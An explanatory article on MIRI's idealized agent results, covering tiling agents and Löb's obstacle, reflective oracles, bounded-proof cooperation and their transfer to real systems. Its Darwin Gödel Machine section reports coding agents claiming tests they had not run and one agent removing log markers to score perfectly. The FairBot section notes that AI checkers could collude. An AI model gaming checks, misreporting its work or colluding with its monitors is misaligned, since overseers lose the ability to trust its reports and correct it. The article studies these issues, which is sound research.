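# Reflective oracles, logical induction and tiling agents: three idealized results from MIRI and what carried over to real systems

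## Why study agents with unlimited computing power

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, worked with outside collaborators on three mathematical results about agents that reason about themselves or about agents like them. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an agent could justify building a successor that reasons as it does. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents predict one another without contradiction, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant,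 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* describes it as "theoretical rather than practical".

The work belonged to a MIRI programme called Agent Foundations. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein put logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection" (roughly, reasoning about a successor whose exact actions you cannot foresee) under the heading of highly reliable agent designs. The method throughout was to analyse idealized agents with unlimited or absurdly large computing power, in order to separate what is hard to understand from what is merely slow to compute. Real systems are bounded, meaning they have to finish within realistic limits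 on time and memory.

### Chess and the Jupiter-sized computer

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that he and his colleagues looked for problems by asking what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter.

Some AI problems, such as reinforcement learning, pass that test easily. In reinforcement learning, a program tries to maximize a numerical reward. With enough computing power, it can treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the reward comes from. It discards the hypotheses that contradict its observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes the actions they predict will earn the most reward. We know how to write this program, although it would need far too much computing power to run in practice.

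A goal such as "make as much diamond as possible" requires more than the brute-force method, which uses only the score that each hypothesis predicts. A program with this goal has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and still be able to identify them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares did not know how to write that program even for a computer with unlimited power, and he took this as a sign that a concept was missing.

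His historical example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had to be a hoax. He was right (there was a man inside), but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess at all, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and moves in chess do not. Claude Shannon refuted this in 1950 by describing a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. The tree is finite, but no computer could search all of it. Shannon then described versions that needed less computation, which search part of the tree and score the positions there by counting pieces. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed further ideas that Shannon did not have, but someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have begun to write a chess program.

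Soares wrote that the purpose of a formal solution is "not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue never computed a full game tree, but its builders used the theory's idea of a game tree and of searching it backwards from the outcomes. Soares made the same case for probability theory, which engineers use constantly although nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He also cited Turing, Church and Kolmogorov as people who laid foundations well before the applications arrived. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many formal programmes led nowhere.

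Practitioners knew that the method can also fail. *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki entry written for alignment researchers, starts with the obvious problem that nobody can run the code, so some mistakes go uncaught. A theorist can also simplify away the very thing that was confusing. For example, if an agent could check a proposed successor by simulating it exactly, the problem of trust would disappear, but only because the agent must be bigger than its successor, which is no use if the successor is meant to be an improvement. Or a theorist can hide the confusion in a symbol, such as a term for "all effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware", without saying how to compute it. The entry's remedy is to insist on pseudocode that would run on a computer too large to physically exist.

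### Programs that defeat their predictors

Unlimited computing power leaves one difficulty standing, and all three results are attempts to deal with it. Imagine a program called Predict that reads the source code of any other program and announces, after some finite time, whether that program will output 0 or 1. Somebody then writes a program called Contrary, which does two things:

1. It runs Predict on Contrary's own source code.
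2. If the answer is 1 it outputs 0, and if the answer is 0 it outputs 1.

Any output Predict gives for Contrary is wrong. A faster computer does not help, because Contrary contains Predict and speeds up along with it. If Predict works by simulating its subject, the simulation contains another simulation, and so on without end. Constructing a program or sentence that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts about it is called diagonalization.

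An agent that models its rivals as ordinary programs faces the same problem as Predict whenever a rival is also modelling it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano noted that attempts to treat both the players of a game and their surroundings as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a program) "fail for standard diagonalization reasons".

Using probabilities solves this problem. Suppose Predict outputs a probability p that Contrary will output 1, and Contrary then outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. The prediction is correct if p = 1 − p, so p = ½ works. This value is a fixed point of the function f(p) = 1 − p, meaning that the function maps it to itself. For agents, a fixed point is a set of beliefs that stay correct after all the agents have reacted to them.

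A harder version of Contrary always outputs 1 if p is at most ½ and always outputs 0 otherwise. No announcement is then correct, because f jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ and so has no fixed point. Reflective oracles avoid this problem because they can answer borderline questions at random. Logical inductors settle so near to 50% on sentences of this kind that no fast program can determine whether they are above or below it.

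### Löb's theorem

An agent that tries to predict by proof instead of by simulation faces a similar problem. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers and proof by induction. A statement is provable in a theory if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps using the rules. A theory is sound if everything provable in it is true.

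Since proofs are finite strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that P is provable in the theory. One would like the theory to vouch for itself, that is, to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only where the assurance is worthless:

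If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Here T is Peano arithmetic or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list, and ⊢ means "proves". In words, if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this means that if T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", then T proves 0 = 1 and is useless. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in T, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As a result, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that relies on proofs in an equally strong theory, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

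"Unlimited computing power" can mean several different things. A function is computable if some program gives the right value for every input after finitely many steps. It is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right value, without indicating how close they are. Whether a given program will ever halt is limit computable, because we can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. A "yes" is final, but this method never confirms a "no", however long the program runs.

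Polynomial time is a far stricter requirement, under which the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, n³ steps is a million and 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰. Because of gaps like this, theorists use polynomial time as a rough border between feasible and infeasible computation.

### The objection from learned systems

Modern AI systems are neural networks that developers train on data. Their reasoning is not programmed by hand, and they do not search for proofs before acting, so it is not obvious how theorems about ideal reasoners apply to them.

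The most thorough outside review of the question came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the four written papers among themselves to review, and eight outside academics also assessed them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda alone. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They thought the reviewed output amounted to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student.

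The reviewers were not given the tiling paper or the reflective oracles paper. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, to judge what one more hire might contribute, and wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over Christiano's earlier collaborations with MIRI. The reviewers did consider logical induction, but as an unpublished result that MIRI presented in person to Dewey and Christiano, without outside review. Their judgement of quality therefore barely applies to two of the three results, though their judgement of relevance applies to the whole approach. Open Philanthropy called its view on relevance particularly tentative, and reported that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. It gave $500,000, whereas full support would have been $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine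 Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a further $3.75 million over three years.

A more philosophical form of the doubt, familiar among alignment researchers, rests on a comparison between momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum obeys an exact equation, while fitness is just as useful to biologists but can't be written down for an animal without describing more or less its whole body and habitat. If intelligence is like fitness, then "perfect rationality" may mean no more than "perfect fitness" does, and a theorem about the limit may be no guide to the machines people will build. Defenders reply that the theory of evolution was valuable even though fitness is messy. They add that logical induction is about reasoners who have not had time to finish their deductions, so it is a poor example of excessive focus on the limit.

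Readers of Soares's essay also raised the matter in 2015. Jacob Cannell argued that machine learning resembles computer graphics, where practitioners use endless approximations and test techniques by experiment, and nobody bothers with proofs. Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited resources creates the paradoxes, and suggested starting from strictly finite agents and treating the infinite case as a limit.

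That last point is only partly right. Contrary has to run Predict and then do a little more, so it always takes longer than Predict, and a predictor with a bigger computing budget than its subject avoids the problem. But two agents with equal budgets don't have this advantage over each other, and an agent doesn't have it over a more capable successor that it builds. The difficulty remains in these cases, which are the ones MIRI cared about, although it is still an open question how often a trained network would run into it.

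Soares replied to Cannell that he was not looking for exact solutions. He argued that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could also have said that only heuristics work in the real world. They would then have missed graphical models, with which Judea Pearl and others gave reasoning under uncertainty a sound basis. Soares suspected that more tools of that kind were still missing. Cannell replied that graphical models had quickly displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced them nearly everywhere. He listed Go programs among the exceptions. Within a year, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players by combining neural networks, which supports Cannell's view, with tree search, which supports Soares's.

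### MIRI's change of direction

According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI began focusing on Agent Foundations in 2013, turned to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017–2020, and made policy and communications its new priority in 2024. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year statement that alignment research, its own and the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left in mid-2024 because, according to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

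This judgement is about time and does not concede that the questions were the wrong ones. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one MIRI employee, speaking personally, still called the team's work "a slam dunk at the time", but said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The same discussion includes the remark that AI systems have turned out to be "grown rather than crafted", which is close to the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers expected the least from the theory. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. By autumn 2026, the recent items on its updates page were mostly policy memos and public outreach.

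### What would count as transfer

If the aim was to remove confusion, the results shouldn't be dismissed just because nobody runs them, but that aim doesn't excuse them from ever applying to real machines. "Transfer" to bounded systems can mean three things, and chess and computability provide a clear example of each.

- The algorithm can be run in practice. Shannon's exhaustive approach does work for small enough positions: computers have worked out perfect play for chess endgames with up to seven pieces on the board.
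- The theorem has a version with explicit resource limits. Diagonalization has one in the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s. It shows that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot.
- The idea has shaped the design or analysis of a working system, as the game tree shaped Deep Blue.

Influence on design is the easiest of these to claim, but it is the hardest to check because engineers might have arrived at the same design without the theory. Showing it requires evidence that somebody used the idea, and a resemblance noticed afterwards is much weaker evidence.

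## Tiling agents and the problem of trusting a successor

In 2003, ten years before MIRI's paper on the subject, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its source code and the reward it should collect. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The machine makes a rewrite when it finds a proof that doing so now would bring more expected reward than searching further. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argued that every such change is globally optimal, because "searching further" already covers all the other rewrites the machine might find.

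That guarantee is of little use if few useful rewrites have proofs. A rewritten machine will usually make further decisions of its own. If it makes them by proof, the old machine must prove in advance that decisions made this way turn out well. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most natural proof strategy fails.

### The obstacle, step by step

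Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G. One action it can take is building another agent. They also required the parent to approve its successor without working out beforehand what the successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle.

Suppose the successor has the same goal, the same theory and the same rule for acting. The parent would like to reason as follows:

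1. The successor will take an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b achieves G.
2. So if the successor takes b, then "b achieves G" is provable in T.
3. So if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.

The parent establishes the first two steps by reading the successor's code. For the third, it must prove in T that if "b achieves G" is provable in T, then b achieves G. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves that b achieves G. The parent can therefore vouch only for actions it has already checked itself, which is what the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

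A 100-litre water tank contains 95 litres, and a pump can add 2 litres a minute. The goal is that the tank never overflows. The successor will run the pump for ten minutes only if it proves in T that 95 + 20 ≤ 100. The parent can easily prove that this is false, but it needs to prove that the successor won't run the pump, which means proving that T contains no proof of 115 ≤ 100. Since T proves that 115 is greater than 100, a proof of the opposite would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. So proving that the successor won't run the pump amounts to proving that T is consistent, and a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. A two-minute run avoids this problem because T proves that 99 ≤ 100, but then the parent has already done the sum itself.

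### Weaker theories, and theories without end

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that T₀ contains no proof of 115 ≤ 100, so it can hand the pump to an agent that uses T₀. But that agent can't approve any successor that relies on proofs in T₀. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors. Continuing the numbering into the infinite ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers, doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps. Each successor also knows less mathematics than the agent that built it, even if it is meant to be an improvement.

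Yudkowsky's short note *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) examines whether a sequence of theories can descend forever, with each theory proving that everything the next one proves is true. In its example, somebody must eventually press a button, and there is a new agent every day. Each day's agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved that a later one will. Since today's agent trusts tomorrow's agent's proofs, it concludes that somebody will press the button after today, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

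All of these agents have proved something false. A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong generalizes the example. If each theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be consistent, but then they are true only in a world where an agent presses the button on a "day" that comes after every day one could count to.

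The tiling paper gets an endless sequence of theories by requiring each one to prove only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for goals of the form "X never happens", because if X did happen, a finite calculation would reveal it, and a consistent theory containing arithmetic can't contradict a finite calculation. It isn't enough for the button, where the claim is that something will happen on an unspecified day.

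The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians believe to be consistent. Roughly, the nth theory has an axiom that if the first contradiction in ZFC appears at position m in a list of all proofs, then m − n further levels of trust are available. Each theory has one level fewer than the theory before it, but if ZFC is consistent, there is no such m and the levels never run out. The agents' trust in each other then depends on a fact about set theory that has nothing to do with tanks or pumps, which makes it hard to see the construction as an explanation of why one reasoner should trust another.

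Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, another workaround in the paper, lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works for many types of data. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, an agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. So from "my successor has proved that the tank is safe for κ days", the parent can conclude that the tank is safe for κ − 1 days. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion differs slightly from what the successor proved. The agents also can't put off the button forever, because everything the theory proves is true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. However, each handover lowers κ by one, so agents have to express their goals in a way that still works as κ shrinks. In a separate note,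 Fallenstein also found that in one formalization the agents' mathematical strength still declines.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented these as technical ways around the obstacle and said they only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Their basic agent accepts any action that provably reaches the goal, without ranking such actions as better or worse. They extended the analysis to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and called their treatment of probability and expected utility "very crude". They left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

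Part of this work reached software. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They got past Löb's theorem by assuming a large cardinal (an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists) and using it to build a model of the logic inside the logic. They also implemented a relative of parametric polymorphism, which requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions and is meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. The code runs, but it is a tool for proving things about such systems and includes no agent that uses it.

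### Does trust need proof?

People trust each other without proofs, and an agent that weighs probabilities could do the same. It might hand over the pump because its successor is very likely to get the sum right. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. They set out to supply such results, in what they call mathematical sketches.

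In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. Some agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent will keep its money once it has seen heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, avoids this by choosing the response that looks best from the agent's original beliefs, as if the agent had committed in advance.

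Demski and colleagues first treat a version of the theory in which the agent picks a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single step. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it, and by fairness the two are worth the same. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is sound, but the agent hardly has to trust anyone, because it makes every decision at the start, which no realistic agent could do.

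In the more realistic version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and anything else earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is less than one-third likely to be green, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Demski and colleagues rule out such failures by assumption, and then prove that the agent has no strict preference for self-modification. They acknowledge that this relies on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

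A third theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The main one, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is that the agent expects its future choice to fit its present one as well as possible. The agent then gains nothing by forcing a future action, because its future self would choose at least as well unforced. The agent must still be logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every consequence of its beliefs, and this removes most of what makes a successor unpredictable.

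A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, covers agents that make mistakes. If an agent's faith in its future choice is off by at most ε, it can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. Errors about which action will come out best and about its own decision procedure add to this bound. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions and takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, the average error tends to zero, although individual decisions can still go wrong.

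This needs further conditions, one being that the agent's present choice gives it no evidence about its future choice. The follow-up gives a small example of what goes wrong without this condition. Action A is better than action B whatever the agent does next. If the next move is good, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.8. If the next move is bad, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.1. But if the agent expects to make the bad move after A and the good move after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The agent could do without the condition by accepting a suboptimal policy or by committing itself to explore.

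So the Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that insist on proof, and Armstrong's point holds. Assumptions about the agent's opinion of its own future choices replace the obstacle, and nobody has shown that a trained system satisfies them. The theorems also rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

### Cooperation by bounded proof

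Löb's theorem is an obstacle to an agent's general trust in proofs, but other agents can use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could follow the rule of cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then adding a single comment to the opponent's code would end the cooperation.

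FairBot, which is sturdier, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either got this outcome wrong or gave a bad argument for it. A short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, because each would find it. That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the proof exists.

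The ordinary theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching, so Critch proved a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose T proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters then p(k) is true. If f grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. The logarithm appears because writing down k takes about log k characters.

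In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used the proof checker Lean to prove a bounded Löb's theorem and FairBot's cooperation with itself, for a specific theory based on Peano arithmetic. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code. Critch had assumed that the work of checking a proof inside the theory grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound that grows with the 16th power of the length, which is enough for the result to hold.

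This is transfer of the second kind, a theorem with explicit resource limits, but it isn't yet a practical algorithm. The proofs show that a threshold for k exists without giving its value, which Levine lists as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues call the search itself computationally impractical. The results about what the programs do come from proofs, not from running them.

Their work also bears on the original obstacle. For any particular n, a theory can prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than n symbols, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. So a parent can show that a successor limited to proofs of that length will never prove that 115 ≤ 100. For bounded agents, the obstacle is how long the parent's own proof has to be. Whether the parent can always do this in about n symbols is an open question. If it can't, each generation needs a smaller limit than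 the last, which brings back the problem with weaker theories. This open question also leaves the outcomes of some of the games unknown, because FairBot sometimes has to prove that another program's search will fail.

Real AI systems rarely see each other's full workings, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs with partial information about their opponents. Cooperation appeared abruptly as that information increased. In one set of simulations, with programs that cooperated only if at least 80% confident in their opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs had 47% of the information needed to identify each other. At 48%, every simulated population came to cooperate fully. AI systems assigned to check each other could also use such cooperation to collude. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to bridge the gap between these toy programs and large neural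 networks.

### Tests in place of proofs

The best-known descendant of Schmidhuber's machine replaces proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) argued that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, each a program built around a language model that stays fixed. The system picks an agent from the archive and has it rewrite its own code, for example to add better editing tools. It then scores the new version on programming benchmarks and adds it to the archive if it works. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

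The system explicitly draws on Schmidhuber's work, but it leaves out the part that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied. A benchmark of how well a new agent writes code today doesn't directly measure how well that agent will judge its own successors, and agents can game it. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run, so Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers in the logs. One resulting agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

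## Reflective oracles and agents that predict each other

An agent that builds a successor can inspect it before it acts, but two agents that act at the same moment can't both wait to see what the other decides. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power that can read each other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can work this out and play tails. But the first can work that out too, and would then play tails. Whatever pair of definite choices they make, one player would do better by switching.

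Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players randomize. If both toss a fair coin, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. But the theory requires a list of the players, and it treats them differently from everything else in the world. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano wanted agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of their surroundings, like rocks or clouds.

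Their solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult about questions no program could answer by itself. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A program that consults a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but can't, in general, predict other programs that consult one. A stronger oracle could handle those programs but not, in general, the programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on. A reflective oracle avoids this regress by answering questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

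### What the oracle answers

The programs may toss coins, so each has some probability of giving a particular output. A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which halts and outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle's answer, written O(M, p), obeys three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
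- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The third rule prevents diagonalization. Take a program M that outputs 1 − O(M, 0.3). M queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 30%, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If 1 − q were above 0.3, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so 1 − q would be 0, which is not above 0.3. If 1 − q were below 0.3, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so 1 − q would be 1, which is not below 0.3. So 1 − q must be 0.3. The oracle therefore answers 1 with probability 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Either answer is allowed because M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. The oracle draws a fresh answer at every call, so M can't get the next answer by asking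 beforehand.

A full reflective oracle has to do this for all programs at once, although any of them may ask about any other. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary table of guesses. The table gives a probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and a probability that each program outputs 1. They then revise it as follows:

1. For each question (M, p), compare the guess for M with p. If the guess is higher, the oracle's probability of answering 1 becomes 1. If it is lower, the probability becomes 0. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
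2. For each program, carry out one step of its computation and use the guess for the program in its new state. If the step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, average the guesses for the possible results. If the program has halted, use its actual output.

A table describes a reflective oracle if it is a permitted revision of itself. The harder version of Contrary had no fixed point because its response jumped, and the first step of the revision fills the gap by allowing every value at the jump. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps like this, which assign a set of points to each point. Roughly, it guarantees that some point belongs to the set assigned to it if the sets are convex (they contain everything between any two of their members) and don't change abruptly. There are infinitely many programs, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. The proof shows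 that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one.

### Choosing an action with one question

Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or action 1. It has a model of the world, which takes an action and returns the outcome, and the model may contain other agents of the same kind. Running the model over and over to see which action does better is risky, since those agents might be doing the same. So the agent asks about a program E that outputs 1 with probability

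(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of the two outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, the expected utilities determine E's overall probability. It is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks for O(E, ½) and does whatever the answer is.

If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, we can set their utilities to 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on. Each comparison takes one oracle call, and every call returns an answer, so agents can model each other without running forever.

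Suppose two of these agents play Matching Pennies. If the second played heads more than half the time, heads would be the better choice for the first, and the oracle would make it play heads every time. Tails would then be better for the second, so it would never play heads, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out playing heads less than half the time. Both agents must therefore be indifferent, and the oracle gives each of them heads or tails with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it.

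The second half of that theorem shows a limitation of the theory, which assumes that the agents are coordinated and doesn't explain how they came to be. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, as is both keeping right, and so is both tossing a coin, though they then crash half the time. Each equilibrium has its own oracle. With the oracle for keeping left, two drivers who have never met, in a country with no traffic laws, will both keep left because the oracle's answers already agree.

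In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

### Building a small oracle

We can also construct oracles from equilibria, at least for a finite list of questions. The list must be closed, meaning that its programs ask only questions on the list, and bounded, meaning that no program makes more than some fixed number B of calls. For n such questions, Fallenstein and colleagues describe an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives the probabilities with which the oracle should answer.

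The contrary program needs one question and one call, so its game has three players. The first player chooses 1 with probability q. It gets 0.3 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the second player chooses 0, and nothing otherwise. The third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies with the second, with payoffs that force the second player's probability of choosing 1 to equal the first's. The first player then mixes its choices only if 1 − q = 0.3, so q = 0.7 again.

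Any method of finding Nash equilibria will therefore produce such an oracle, so an ordinary computer can find one in small cases. But the games grow quickly. Ten questions with up to three calls each need 70 players, whose choices can combine in about 10²¹ ways.

### The grain of truth problem

So far the agents have known the game and each other's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked what happens when players have to learn how their opponents behave. They considered a game repeated forever, in which each player starts with a prior (a probability for each strategy the others might be using), updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best response. If every prior gives nonzero probability to what the others really do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

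The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It starts with the set of all strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set, so players who expect only these strategies are right about each other. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Adding that response changes what the players believe, which changes the best response again.

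The same problem affects two definitions of an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, predicts a sequence by treating every program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) adds actions. It is the brute-force reward maximizer from Soares's essay with no limit on program length. But no program can compute AIXI's choices, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't one of the first one's hypotheses, and neither AIXI has a grain of truth about the other.

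Leike and colleagues replaced the ordinary programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Some of these programs never produce an output, and the oracle consistently divides their missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. The ideal mixture over all these programs and the best response to it are then also programs that can consult the oracle. The best response needs only the kind of question described above. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds with other agents as powerful as itself.

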